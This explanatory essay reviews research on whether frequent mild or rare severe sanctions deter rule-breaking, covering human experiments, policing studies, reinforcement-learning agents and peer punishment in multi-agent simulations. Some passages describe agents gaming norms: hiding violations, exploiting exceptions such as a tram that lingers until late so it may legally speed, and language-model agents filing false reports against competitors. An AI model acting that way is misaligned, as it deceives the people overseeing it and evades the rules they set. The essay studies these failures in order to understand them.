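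Players facing frequent mild attacks avoided the bad planet more, though the effect was modest, explaining about 6 percent of the variation in avoidance. The players fell into three types. Seventy, whom Zeng and colleagues call Sensitive, worked out which planet was responsible and avoided it. Another 126, the Unaware, changed their behaviour only after the experimenters told them. The remaining 71, the Compulsive, largely carried on even after being told and passing a test on the information. Frequent attacks made players more likely to be Sensitive, and rare ones made them more likely to be Compulsive. Attack probability had no significant further effect on avoidance once the analysis accounted for player type.

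The insensitive players failed to connect the pirates to their own clicks, though they disliked the pirates as much as everyone else did. They also didn't enjoy the rewards more or mind the losses less. Their failure differs from underestimating q, because a learner has to know which action is punished before it can estimate how often that happens. Frequent punishment gives it more chances to see the connection. Most of the 128 players who returned six months later fell into the same type as before, so the types were fairly stable. However, the pirates weren't punishing anyone for breaking a rule, so the experiment bears on how people learn from losses and only indirectly on norms.

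Roth and colleagues' experiment on gentle enforcement comes closer to testing the five-experience rule itself. Groups of four online participants played 60 rounds of a game modelled on behaviour in a pandemic. Reckless behaviour earned 1 point 98 percent of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, for an average of -0.22 points. Responsible behaviour earned nothing and carried no risk if all four players were responsible, but if anyone was reckless, the responsible players also had a 2 percent chance of losing 60 points.

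In the alert condition, an imaginary phone app fully protected responsible players from the others. Players in the always-enforce condition had no such protection, but they lost an extra 1.2 points for every reckless choice.

| Condition | Average payoff of a reckless choice | Responsible choices predicted by the five-experience rule | Responsible choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | -0.22 | 9% | 9% |
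| Alert | -0.22 | 9% | 9% |
| Always enforce | -1.42 | 100% | 85% |
| Mostly enforce | -0.16 | 78% | 60% |

Punishment in the alert condition was in effect rare but severe. Acting irresponsibly earned a gain of 1, with a 2 percent chance of losing 61 relative to that gain. Acting responsibly was safe and better on average, but people did it only 9 percent of the time. A rival model, in which people reason about what others will do, predicted 89 percent.

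The 85 percent comes from an unfair comparison, so it isn't good evidence for small, certain penalties. The penalty of 1.2 also made recklessness much worse on average. When the others were responsible, it made recklessness worse than responsible behaviour in every round, so anyone comparing the payoffs would have responded to it.

Roth and colleagues therefore ran the fourth condition, with 48 new participants. Reckless players lost the extra 1.2 points only 95 percent of the time and gained 24 extra points otherwise. Recklessness now earned slightly more on average than it did without enforcement, but it was still usually the worse choice, and 60 percent of choices were responsible. The same rule predicted 78 percent, so the direction of the predicted effect was right but its size was too large. This condition doesn't strictly hold qs fixed, because it mixes penalties with bonuses, but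 it does separate how often violating turns out badly from how badly it turns out on average. Participants responded mainly to how often.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear but mostly supports the same conclusion. In an intervention Erev and Marx describe, proctors of college exams delayed drawing up the seating map, which can help prove cheating and justify a harsh punishment. Instead, they moved students who seemed to be looking around to the front row. Each student who was moved lost about a minute, and the intervention reduced cheating.

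Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70 percent, while a higher fine added little. The study measures how drivers respond after they are punished, so it does not compare two policies with equal expected fines. It does suggest that much of what drivers learn from a ticket is that speed limits are enforced.

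*Regulation enforcement*, an analysis of mining data from 2004 to 2009, found that higher penalties did not improve safety while the inspection rate stayed the same. More inspections did reduce accidents once the higher penalties were in force. But inspections may work only when the penalties are high enough to deter, so more of them might not have reduced accidents under the old penalties.

### When severity deters more

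Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found the opposite. In her experiment, 139 students in Australia decided in each of 30 periods whether to comply with a regulation, given a cost of complying, a probability of inspection and a fine. The cost of complying is the gain from violating, written g here. Friesen varied the probability and the fine while keeping their product fixed. At the end, she drew one period at random to determine what each student earned from these choices.

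Risk aversion gives a clear reason to expect severity to win. For a person with income y and utility function U, a given percentage increase in s makes violating less attractive than the same percentage increase in q does if

U′(y - s) > (U(y) - U(y - s))/s.

The left side is how much one more dollar of penalty would hurt, and the right side is how much each dollar of the existing penalty hurts on average. The left side is larger for a risk-averse person, because every further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Friesen measured risk attitudes with a separate set of lotteries and classified 83 percent of her students as risk-averse.

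She first looked at cases where violating paid on average, because a risk-neutral person would always violate in them and only a risk-averse one might be deterred. In six of ten comparisons, compliance fell significantly as inspections became more likely and fines smaller. With a compliance cost of 11 and an expected fine of 10, for example, it fell from 72 to 45 and then to 30 percent. Across all these cases, raising the probability of inspection by one percentage point, with the fine reduced to keep the expected fine the same, lowered the probability of compliance by slightly less than one point. Where violating lost money on average, four of six comparisons showed no significant difference, and the other two showed differences in opposite directions.

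The periods in which complying cost 5 show how uneven the pattern was.

| Expected fine | Fine of 20 | Fine of 10 | Fine of about 7 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% comply (q = 0.1) | 19% (q = 0.2) | | |
| 4 | 33% (q = 0.2) | 49% (q = 0.4) | 17% (q = 0.6) | 17% (q = 0.8) |
| 6 | 79% (q = 0.3) | 81% (q = 0.6) | 68% (q = 0.8) | |

Halving the fine from 20 to 10 and doubling the inspections never reduced compliance significantly here, and in the middle row it raised compliance. Compliance clearly dropped only with the mildest fines. A fine of 5 cannot deter anyone who cares only about money, because a caught violator is no worse off than someone who complied.

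Friesen cites a 1995 experiment by Block and Gerety in which students, like Friesen's participants, responded more to the size of the fine, while prisoners responded more to the probability of detection. Studies of actual crime rates have also tended to find that probability matters more. Friesen points out that those studies have to estimate the odds of punishment from past records, which may bear little relation to what offenders believe. Her own participants knew the odds, which avoids that problem but means they didn't have to learn them.

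### Described odds and experienced odds

A popular explanation for the conflicting results is that people treat stated odds differently from odds they learn through experience. In a classic study of gambles with stated odds by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 83 percent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, so participants seem to have given the small probability too much weight. People who learn about a gamble by playing it repeatedly tend to do the reverse, choosing as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. Teodorescu and colleagues use it to explain the earlier support for severe punishment, noting that this support relied on one-off decisions with stated odds.

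Experience can override a description of the odds. In an experiment reported by Erev and Marx, people chose repeatedly between a guaranteed 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a 1 percent chance and 1 otherwise. The odds were on the screen throughout. People took the gamble 55 percent of the time in the first five rounds, before any feedback, but only 41 percent of the time once they could see the outcomes, which gave no new information about the odds. The experiment tested a rare gain, but if rare penalties work similarly, a harsh punishment should deter best when it is first announced and deter less as violations go unpunished.

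However, the gap explains Friesen's results poorly, because it concerns rare events and almost none of her sanctions were rare. The lowest positive inspection probability was 10 percent, and the larger fine showed no advantage in the comparison that included it. Her clearest effects came at higher probabilities, where ordinary risk aversion is enough to explain them.

People don't always overweight a rare loss, even when it is described to them. Participants in the pandemic game read a complete description of the payoffs before they started. If they had overweighted the described disaster, most people in the alert condition would have chosen the safe option at first and drifted away from it later, but only 15 percent chose it in the first round. Roth and colleagues suggest that the overweighting depends on how the choice is framed. That seems right, but it means the description-experience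 gap has less predictive power than its popularity implies.

The experiments also differ in whether violating brought a net gain on average, which may matter as much as the source of the odds. Friesen's main result comes from cases in which it did, and there even a learner that relies on small samples need not be deterred more by frequent punishment. Suppose the gain from violating is 1 and the expected sanction is 0.5. Violating looks worthwhile in about 90 percent of samples of five when q = 0.25 and s = 2, but in only 77 percent when q = 0.05 and s = 10. The rare penalty deters better here because one occurrence in five is enough to produce a net loss, while the mild penalty must occur three times.

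The evidence that probability matters more than severity is therefore strongest where sanctions are rare, people encounter them repeatedly, and violating leaves them worse off in the long run. Friesen's results are the better guide when people decide based on a stated fine and a stated, fairly high chance of inspection.

### Which artificial learners share the bias

The small-sample argument is arithmetic, so it applies to software as well as to people, but the size of the effect depends on how the software's memory works and which outcomes it observes. The calculation for five violations assumes that the learner keeps finding out what violating would have led to, even when it complies. Participants in the pandemic game did, because the screen showed the payoff of the option they had rejected. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes only the outcome of the action it took.

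Suppose the learner picks at random on one step in ten. It then violates on 95 percent of steps when violating looks worthwhile and on 5 percent when it doesn't. In the rare-severe regime, 77 percent of its violations leave no sanction among the last five violations, and the next violation follows after about one step. The other 23 percent leave at least one sanction among the last five, and the next violation takes 20 steps on average. The average gap between violations is about 5.3 steps, so the learner violates about 19 percent of the time, far below 77 percent. Large penalties are rare, but each one deters the learner for long enough to make up for much of the difference.

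| Type of learner, with qs = 1.5 in both regimes | Violation rate, frequent-mild | Violation rate, rare-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all experience, fully learned, no exploration | 0% | 0% |
| Last five violations, also sees what violating would have brought | 10% | 77% |
| Last five violations, sees only its own outcomes, explores | about 5.5% | about 19% |
| Value estimate with α = 0.1, same exploration | about 5% | about 9% |
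| Last outcome only, also sees what violating would have brought | 25% | 95% |

Frequent punishment does at least as well in every row, but its advantage ranges from 0 to 70 percentage points. A designer can reduce this advantage by giving the agent a longer memory or a lower learning rate, but can't make those changes to people.

Risk aversion carries over from people to reinforcement learners only if someone builds it in. If a learner gives double weight to outcomes that are worse than it expected, severity has a stronger long-run effect than probability, much as it did for Friesen's students. A simple value learner cannot overweight a penalty because someone mentioned it, since it cannot read announcements.

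Language models seem to share the human tendency to neglect rare losses. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 rounds of a choice between a certain zero and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of winning 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10, which lost 0.1 on average. The models chose the gamble 74 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past rounds. Human participants chose it 71 percent of the time.

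The totals were similar, but the models and the people chose in different ways. Picking whichever option had done better in the previous round matched 81 to 98 percent of the models' choices, but only 67 percent of the human ones. After a loss of 10, the models usually avoided the gamble for one round and then returned to it. That puts them near the bottom row of the table, where the learner responds to how often a sanction comes but not to its size, once the sanction exceeds the gain. Horowitz and Plonsky did not vary the loss while holding its expected value fixed, so this is an inference from one gamble. The gamble also involved no rule that the models could have thought they were breaking.

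## When does a learner draw the wrong lesson from sanctions?

A learner can misjudge enforcement for reasons other than a short memory. Even with a sound update rule, it may stop collecting evidence too early or receive sanctions for the wrong act or at the wrong time. Some of these problems make it violate too often, and others keep it complying long after it has any reason to.

### One sanction can end the learning

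In the rare-severe regime (q = 0.05, s = 30), one sanction stops a greedy learner with α = 0.1 from violating, because it lowers the estimated value of violating from 1 to -2. The learner updates that estimate only when it violates, so the estimate stays at -2 permanently.

The same happens if the true q is only 0.02, when violating is the better choice on average. The first sanction still stops the agent, and the chance of at least one sanction in 100 violations is about 87 percent.

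An agent that overrates an action finds out its mistake because it keeps choosing the action, but an agent that underrates the action stops choosing it, so the mistake persists. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can underestimate an action's payoff even if it only tries the action less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In the paper's example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its payoffs is then -0.141 in expectation, and it is below zero 58.7 percent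 of the time. This happens because a bad start is averaged with only one later payoff, while a good start is averaged with ten. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

A violation is worth -0.5 on average under both enforcement regimes, but the same sampling rule makes a learner underestimate that value much more under rare-severe enforcement. A learner that tries two violations, then either ten more or one more depending on how the first two went, estimates the value at -0.55 on average under frequent-mild enforcement (q = 0.75, s = 2) and at -1.18 under rare-severe enforcement.

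Denrell also proves that most learners end up too pessimistic if payoffs are symmetric around their mean. Rare, severe sanctions make payoffs far from symmetric, and the majority then end up too optimistic. About 54 percent of these learners complete all 12 violations without a sanction and conclude that violating is worth the full gain of 1. The other 46 percent are all too pessimistic, many by a wide margin. The optimists keep violating until a sanction leads them to correct their estimates, but the pessimists have little or no chance to correct theirs.

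More careful learning doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell shows that the bias also affects learners that give recent outcomes more weight, as the standard value update does, even if their starting estimate is correct. Bayesian learners are right on average across all the situations their prior covers, but with normally distributed payoffs, most of them still end up with estimates below the prior mean. The usual remedy is to explore more, which leads to more violations.

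An enforcer who wants nobody to break a rule may welcome this bias, because it makes agents avoid violations more than their own interests require. But the bias does harm if the rule is out of date, or if the agent also avoids permitted acts that it can't tell apart from forbidden ones.

### After enforcement stops

A complying learner can find out that enforcement has stopped only by violating, and it usually needs several unpunished violations before its estimate of the value of violating recovers. With α = 0.1, an agent needs 11 unpunished violations after its first rare-severe sanction, compared with 4 for an agent that has learned the correct value of -0.5 under frequent-mild enforcement.

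How long this takes depends on how often the agent tries violating. Suppose it picks at random on one step in twenty, so that it violates on 2.5 percent of steps. The 11 violations take about 440 steps and the 4 violations about 160. An agent that uses softmax choice tries an action less often when its estimated value is lower. With β = 5, its first violation comes after about 22,000 steps on average if the estimated value of violating is -2, but after about 13 steps if it is -0.5.

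| Choice rule | Average steps until violating looks profitable: frequent-mild, from Q = -0.5 | Rare-severe, from Q = -2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no exploration | never | never |
| Violates on 2.5% of steps through exploration | about 160 | about 440 |
| Softmax with β = 5 | about 26 | about 29,000 |

The table makes severe punishment look more effective than it is, because it covers only agents that have been sanctioned. If enforcement stopped after 11 violations, the 57 percent of rare-severe learners that had never been sanctioned would keep violating.

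Criminologists have studied the same question through police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or the threat of arrest. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. In initial deterrence decay, a crackdown loses its effect while still under way. Sherman attributes this to offenders overestimating the risk at first and then learning that the police don't catch everyone. Residual deterrence is the effect that remains after the crackdown ends, and it can also decay.

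Sorg and colleagues revisited an experiment in Philadelphia in the summer of 2009, in which 240 new police officers patrolled 60 violent areas on foot. The patrols reduced violent crime by 23 percent relative to control areas. The effect weakened over time in areas with 22 weeks of patrols but not in areas with 12 weeks. After the experiment, neither group showed any residual deterrence relative to the control areas, even though some commanders kept a reduced number of foot patrols going, which should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

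In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) found much more persistence in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had previously done almost nothing about drunk driving. They randomly assigned police stations to run evening checkpoints on the best road for catching drunk drivers, to rotate them among the three best roads, or to run none. The crackdowns lasted one to three months.

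Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, counting both the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The rotating checkpoints accounted for most of this. At those stations accidents fell by 35 percent, and the reduction was almost as large after the checks ended as during them. (The paper's abstract attributes the 17 and 25 percent to rotating checkpoints alone, but its main analysis gives them for all treated stations.)

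Banerjee and colleagues explain the results with a model close to the learners described here. Each night a driver chooses whether to drink and drive, and on which road. A driver who stays at home learns nothing about police activity that night. According to the fitted model, drivers at first expected a crackdown to last only about three days. But they could stay away much longer, because they disliked meeting the police so much that even a small chance of it outweighed the benefit of the trip.

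A final round of checks took place on the second-best road a week after the crackdown. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. Stations that had only checked the best road caught 32 percent fewer, although that difference lasted only 39 days. Drivers had apparently generalized from one road to another without seeing any enforcement on the second.

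The contrast with Philadelphia may arise because the end of patrols is easier to see than the end of a checkpoint campaign. Anyone on the street can notice that officers no longer patrol it, without committing a crime. A checkpoint that appears on a given road once or twice a fortnight is absent on most nights anyway, so drivers learn little from its absence about whether the campaign has ended. The two studies also cover different offences in different countries, so this explanation is only plausible.

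Barnes, Williams and colleagues, in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, found that some deterrence persisted after visible patrols, but only for days. They randomly reassigned 15 crime hot spots every day for 248 days, and concluded that residual deterrence was greatest when police stayed away for four full days after their last targeted patrol.

Sherman advised police to keep crackdowns short and rotate them at random among many places, leaving each place before the effect wears off and benefiting from whatever deterrence remains. Simulations by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the right length depends on what people already believe. If police can run only 20 checkpoints, and drivers start with the beliefs estimated in Rajasthan, the best plan spreads the checkpoints over 100 days and puts 12 of them on the two less popular roads. This reduces drunk driving by 67 percent in the model.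 If drivers already know the police strategy, the best plan lasts 20 days, puts 90 percent of the checkpoints on the main road, and reduces drunk driving by 97 percent.

Organizations can also return to old habits while oversight formally continues. Choi and Kim (2026), in *The Durability of Compliance Under External Accountability*, studied 36 American police departments, some of which had joined a programme that published their traffic-stop records and increased outside oversight. Officers in those departments at first made fewer stops, especially in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, but eventually made more than before. Waning outside attention, which for a learner would be a falling q, could explain this change. Choi and Kim do not separate this cause from others, such as police practices that the programme never changed.

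### Sanctions on compliant acts

So far, complying has been safe. When compliant acts also bring sanctions, with probability f, deterrence requires (q - f)s > g. Dividing by qs shows how large f can be relative to q:

f/q < 1 - g/(qs).

Both regimes have a gain from violation of 1 and an expected sanction of 1.5, so in each the incentive to comply disappears once the false positive rate reaches a third of q, the probability that a violation is sanctioned. That threshold is one compliant act in four under frequent-mild enforcement and one in 60 under rare-severe enforcement.

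Compliant acts usually far outnumber violations, so even these limits allow many mistaken sanctions. If 5 percent of acts are violations and a compliant act is a third as likely to be sanctioned as a violation (f = q/3), about 86 percent of sanctions fall on compliant acts. A risk-neutral agent that knew the odds would still have a reason to comply when well over half of sanctions were mistaken.

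A learner is less robust because it has to detect the difference in noisy rewards. If f is a fifth of q, complying is better than violating by 0.2 in both regimes. With α = 0.1 and a learner that keeps trying both actions, the difference between its estimates for the two actions has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.26 under frequent-mild enforcement and 1.6 under rare-severe enforcement. Under rare-severe enforcement, the learner's ranking of the two actions is therefore little better than chance, even though complying is still the better choice.

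A mistaken sanction can also cause a hot stove effect that makes the learner avoid complying. For example, a greedy learner in the rare-severe regime might value violating at -2 and complying at 0. One sanction on a compliant act lowers its estimate of complying to -3, so it switches to violating. If its next ten violations go unpunished, which happens about 60 percent of the time, its estimate of violating rises enough to stay above -3 after a single deserved sanction, and the agent keeps violating.

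Economists derived the threshold for courts long before anyone applied it to software. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces it to a 1986 model by Png. If people are risk-neutral, convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person, because each error narrows the gap between q and f by the same amount.

Risk aversion breaks this symmetry. A wrongly convicted innocent person takes the same loss that a wrongly acquitted thief avoids, but has no proceeds from theft, so the loss hurts more. Rizzolli and Stanca tested both errors in two laboratory experiments where participants could steal from one another. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility of stealing constant, so they found no sign that people respond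 to the injustice of wrongful punishment apart from its effect on expected utility. This result concerns people's own decisions to steal, not whether they find wrongful punishment acceptable.

Two objections limit how widely the formula applies. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Lando's argument that punishing someone for a crime another person committed does not weaken deterrence. People might face that risk whether or not they commit a crime themselves, in which case it cancels out when they compare offending with complying. The formula fits better when the enforcer mistakes a compliant act for a violation, because only people who comply face that risk. Ehrlich objects that observers who assume the punished person was guilty will see a wrongful conviction as evidence of effective enforcement, which may deter them more. An agent that learns norms by watching others being sanctioned could make the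 same mistake.

Punishers are especially likely to make mistakes when they aren't sure who broke the norm. In the public goods experiment *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, people were very willing to punish even when they weren't sure who had cooperated. Agents in simulated populations also sometimes punish harmless acts, and language-model agents have filed false reports against their competitors. In none of these cases does a mistake reduce the punisher's own compliance, so nothing guarantees that f stays below the threshold.

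### Sanctions that arrive late

The eighteenth-century reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham held that punishment should be swift as well as certain and severe. Reinforcement learners give a simple reason for this, because most of them discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives d steps later counts for only γ to the power d of its face value. If the gain from violating comes at once and the sanction comes d steps later, violating loses value only if

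γᵈqs > g.

With γ = 0.99 and an expected sanction of 1.5, the discounted sanction exceeds the gain for delays of up to 40 steps and falls slightly below it at 41. For a delay of 100 steps, the expected sanction would have to exceed 2.7 to outweigh the gain. The result is the same in both regimes because the formula depends only on the product qs.

How long a sanction can be delayed and still work depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The limit is about 400 steps at γ = 0.999 but only 3 at γ = 0.9. Banerjee and colleagues assumed a discount factor of 0.95 per night for drivers, which would make an expected sanction of 1.5 ineffective after a week. In their setting, police impounded a drunk driver's vehicle immediately, so most of the punishment may have come quickly.

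This calculation assumes that the agent already knows which action caused the sanction. Working that out is a separate problem, called credit assignment. In standard Q-learning, the agent updates each estimate using the reward it has just received and its current estimate for the next situation. A delayed sanction therefore affects the estimates for earlier actions one step at a time, working backward.

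Suppose every violation brings a sanction of 30 two steps later, with no choices to make in between. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first sanction lowers the estimate for the last step by 3. On the second occasion, the estimate for the middle step falls by about 0.3. The estimate for the violation doesn't change until the third occasion, when it falls by about 0.03, a hundredth of the drop an immediate sanction would have caused the first time. Some methods pass credit back over many steps at once, which speeds this up but does not remove the discounting.

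The problem is worse if the agent has no record that a sanction is pending. A learner that always faces the same situation credits each reward to whatever it has just done. If it mostly complies and violates on 2.5 percent of steps by exploring, about 97.5 percent of its delayed sanctions will arrive while it is complying and lower its estimate of the value of complying. The learner can't distinguish a deserved but late sanction from a false positive, so it can switch to violating even though the enforcer never punished a compliant act. The simplest remedy is to include recent violations in what the agent observes or, if the agent can use one, to attach a notice to the sanction identifying the punished act.

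### Escaping the norm instead of following it

An agent can also learn to avoid sanctions by hiding its violations, as Chilean fish vendors did with illegal sales in a study that Banerjee and colleagues cite. In norm avoidance, the agent exploits an exception to the norm without needing to hide anything, so even a perfect inspector has nothing to punish.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the example of an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. Because the tram earns more by carrying more passengers, it can wait at a stop until it is late, collect extra passengers, and then speed legally to make up the time. Similarly, a person might adopt a dog during a lockdown to be allowed out for walks.

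Norm avoidance differs from the earlier problems because the agent has judged the sanctions correctly. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain of 1 and that triggering an exception reduces that gain by 0.2. In either of the example regimes, an ordinary violation is worth -0.5, complying is worth 0, and using the exception is worth 0.8. Raising q or s makes ordinary violations less attractive but doesn't change the value of using the exception.

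The thesis calls a norm defeated when an exception suspends it. Acting against a defeated norm is not a violation, but the thesis accepts it only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal. For example, a self-driving car may mount the pavement to get past a blocked road, but not if it could take a detour. The second is that the agent defeated the norm while complying on the way to one of its goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have defeated the norm. Any other use of an exception is norm avoidance. Read literally, the formal definition requires both conditions at once, but the worked examples show that either is enough.

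The proposed remedies extend the approach of ranking compliance above reward. The agent learns separate estimates for violations, for acting against a norm whether or not an exception applies, and for defeating a norm. It counts as responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have been more likely to keep the norm in force. The thesis compares three ways of using this information:

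- Lex first minimizes violations, then minimizes acts against norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximizes reward.
- Lex-C adds two priorities before reward. It tries to reach the agent's goals, and among the ways of doing so it prefers the most compliant.
- Lex-O keeps the order of Lex-C but excuses an agent that defeated a norm while taking a compliant and efficient route to one of its goals.

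The thesis tested the three remedies on six small cases. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. All three remedies made the tram leave on time. Lex still drove onto the pavement when a detour was available, because the agent had not caused the blockage. Lex-C corrected this.

Lex-C and Lex-O give different results for an agent in an energy network. The agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. If it takes less to share energy with its neighbours, the thesis considers it fair for the agent to then buy from the grid. Lex-O allows this, but Lex-C forbids it. The thesis acknowledges that readers may disagree about the correct behaviour. If the purchase should be forbidden, Lex-C handles every case correctly.

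The six cases show that the rankings can distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of an exception, but the cases are a weak test of learning. All their actions have deterministic outcomes, and Lex-C and Lex-O also need a designer to specify the agent's goals. Uncertain outcomes would be a particular problem for the test of responsibility. An agent counts as responsible if its action looks even slightly worse at keeping the norm in force, so random errors in its estimates could make it blame itself for harmless choices. The thesis suggests tolerating small differences when outcomes are uncertain, but a wider tolerance would also excuse some deliberate avoidance. The remedies also don't cover two agents that trigger exceptions for each other, since each could truthfully attribute the defeat of its own norm to the other.

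## Can agents learn to comply when the punishers are other learners?

A single learner facing an inspectorate can treat the sanction probability q as part of its environment, but when the punishers are other learners, q depends on what they have learned so far. A violation brings a sanction only if another agent is close enough to see it, recognizes it as a violation, knows how to punish and finds punishing worthwhile, and agents that learn from scratch can't do any of this at first.

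Learning to comply and learning to punish also depend on each other. Agents learn to comply because others punish violations, so they have no reason to comply if hardly anyone punishes. But they learn to punish by practising on violators, and there is little chance to practise when most agents comply.

### The poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in a simulated world full of berries. Each population had 12 learners, eight of which played in each episode of 1,000 time steps. Every agent had its own neural network, which started with random weights and no built-in concept of a norm or a punishment. Agents saw less than half of the world at a time, as coloured pixels, and could move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent.

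The berries came in 24 colours and were so plentiful that the agents hardly competed for them. One colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each berry earned that agent 1 point instead of 4.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: one with no rules, an "important rule" condition in which the poisonous berry was taboo, and a "silly rule" condition in which one harmless berry was also taboo. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change colour, but it could not see the change itself. The mark disappeared when another agent punished the agent that carried it.

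| Event | Points for the agent that acts | Points for its target | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Punishing a marked agent | +15 | -35 | -20 |
| Punishing an unmarked agent | -20 | -35 | -55 |

A taboo berry is worth at most 4 points and a punishment takes 35 points from the violator, so the deterrence threshold is at most 4/35, or about 11 percent. An agent punished once for every nine taboo berries can still make a slight net gain, but one punished once for every eight has a net loss. If the seven other players acted independently, each would have to punish only 1.7 percent of an agent's violations for q to reach 11 percent. Even quite poor peer enforcement can therefore deter violations in this world, which makes the experiment an easy test.

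An agent gains 15 points for punishing a marked agent and loses 20 for punishing an unmarked one. If it can't yet tell them apart, punishing raises its score on average only when more than 20/35 of its targets, about 57 percent, are marked. Punishing also takes time that the agent could spend eating. Since 15 points is worth just under four berries, a long chase isn't worthwhile even when the target is marked.

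Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. An agent ate many other berries before the poison took effect, so it had little chance of connecting the loss with the right one. With a taboo, a bad outcome followed the act much sooner. In both taboo conditions, the time spent poisoned quickly fell below the no-rules level. After the initial learning, these groups also earned more in total, even after Köster and colleagues subtracted the points lost through punishment. Each deserved punishment takes 20 points from the group, and poisoning takes 3 points from each berry, so a punishment produces a net gain if it keeps about seven later berries at their full value.

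The populations learned their skills in a consistent order. Agents first stopped firing at unmarked agents. Punishments of marked agents then rose steeply as agents became better at enforcement. After that, agents ate fewer taboo berries, and punishments declined too because there were fewer violators.

The condition for deterrence when mistakes are possible, (q - f)s > g, explains this order. Agents that fire at random are about as likely to hit compliant agents as violators, so q and the false positive rate f are nearly equal. Complying then brings no advantage, however much punishment there is. Less misdirected firing lowers f, and more skilful enforcement raises q. Complying is certain to be the better choice once q exceeds f by more than 11 percentage points.

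### Why a pointless rule helped

For part of the training, the populations with the extra, harmless taboo earned more reward than those with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each condition, divided the training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each period. The extra taboo gave a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, roughly from 300 million to 600 million steps out of a billion. The advantage in the sixth period is no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. They report no significant advantage in the other seven periods.

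Their explanation is that enforcement skills transfer from one rule to another, but compliance does not. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, while complying requires an agent to recognize the particular berry that is forbidden. With twice as many taboo berries, agents committed more violations early on, which gave the punishers more practice. Violators then faced faster and more reliable punishment, including for eating the poisonous berry. Later in training, agents under two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents under one, although there were twice as many of these berries around.

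Köster and colleagues checked this by taking agents out of training at various points and placing each in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps, with learning turned off. Agents that had trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry.

Differences between populations also fit the explanation, but the evidence is weaker. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of -0.79). With two taboos the correlation was only -0.39, which could easily arise by chance in 15 populations. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations could have other causes, because agents constantly react to each other.

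A pointless rule could help in a second way. Köster and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others in which silly rules let individuals judge more accurately whether their society enforced its rules at all. In the terms used here, a trivial rule that people often break is an easy source of data about q, provided that the same people enforce the serious rules about as diligently.

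The agents lost very little by obeying the harmless taboo, because they could nearly always eat a different berry. A pointless rule against something valuable would have to speed up learning much more to be worth having.

### What the simulation supplied

The taboo was built into the simulation, which marked every violator immediately and without error. It gave agents 35 points for each deserved punishment, more than the 20 points they lost by firing. Köster and colleagues call this reward "hefty" and say that they have not shown that punishment will evolve. They compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful, but citizens did the enforcing and were allowed to take an outlaw's property.

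The useful taboo doesn't raise the hardest problems of deterrence, because eating the poisonous berry harms mainly the agent that eats it. Agents would avoid the berry anyway if they understood its effects, so success with this rule shows that peers can teach each other a useful habit. The harmless taboo is a better test of deterrence because an agent gains a berry by breaking it. The agents learned to avoid that berry too, but the gain was small and the punishment large.

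### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn what counts as a violation from the public record of who could have punished whom and whether they did, instead of starting with a ready-made rule.

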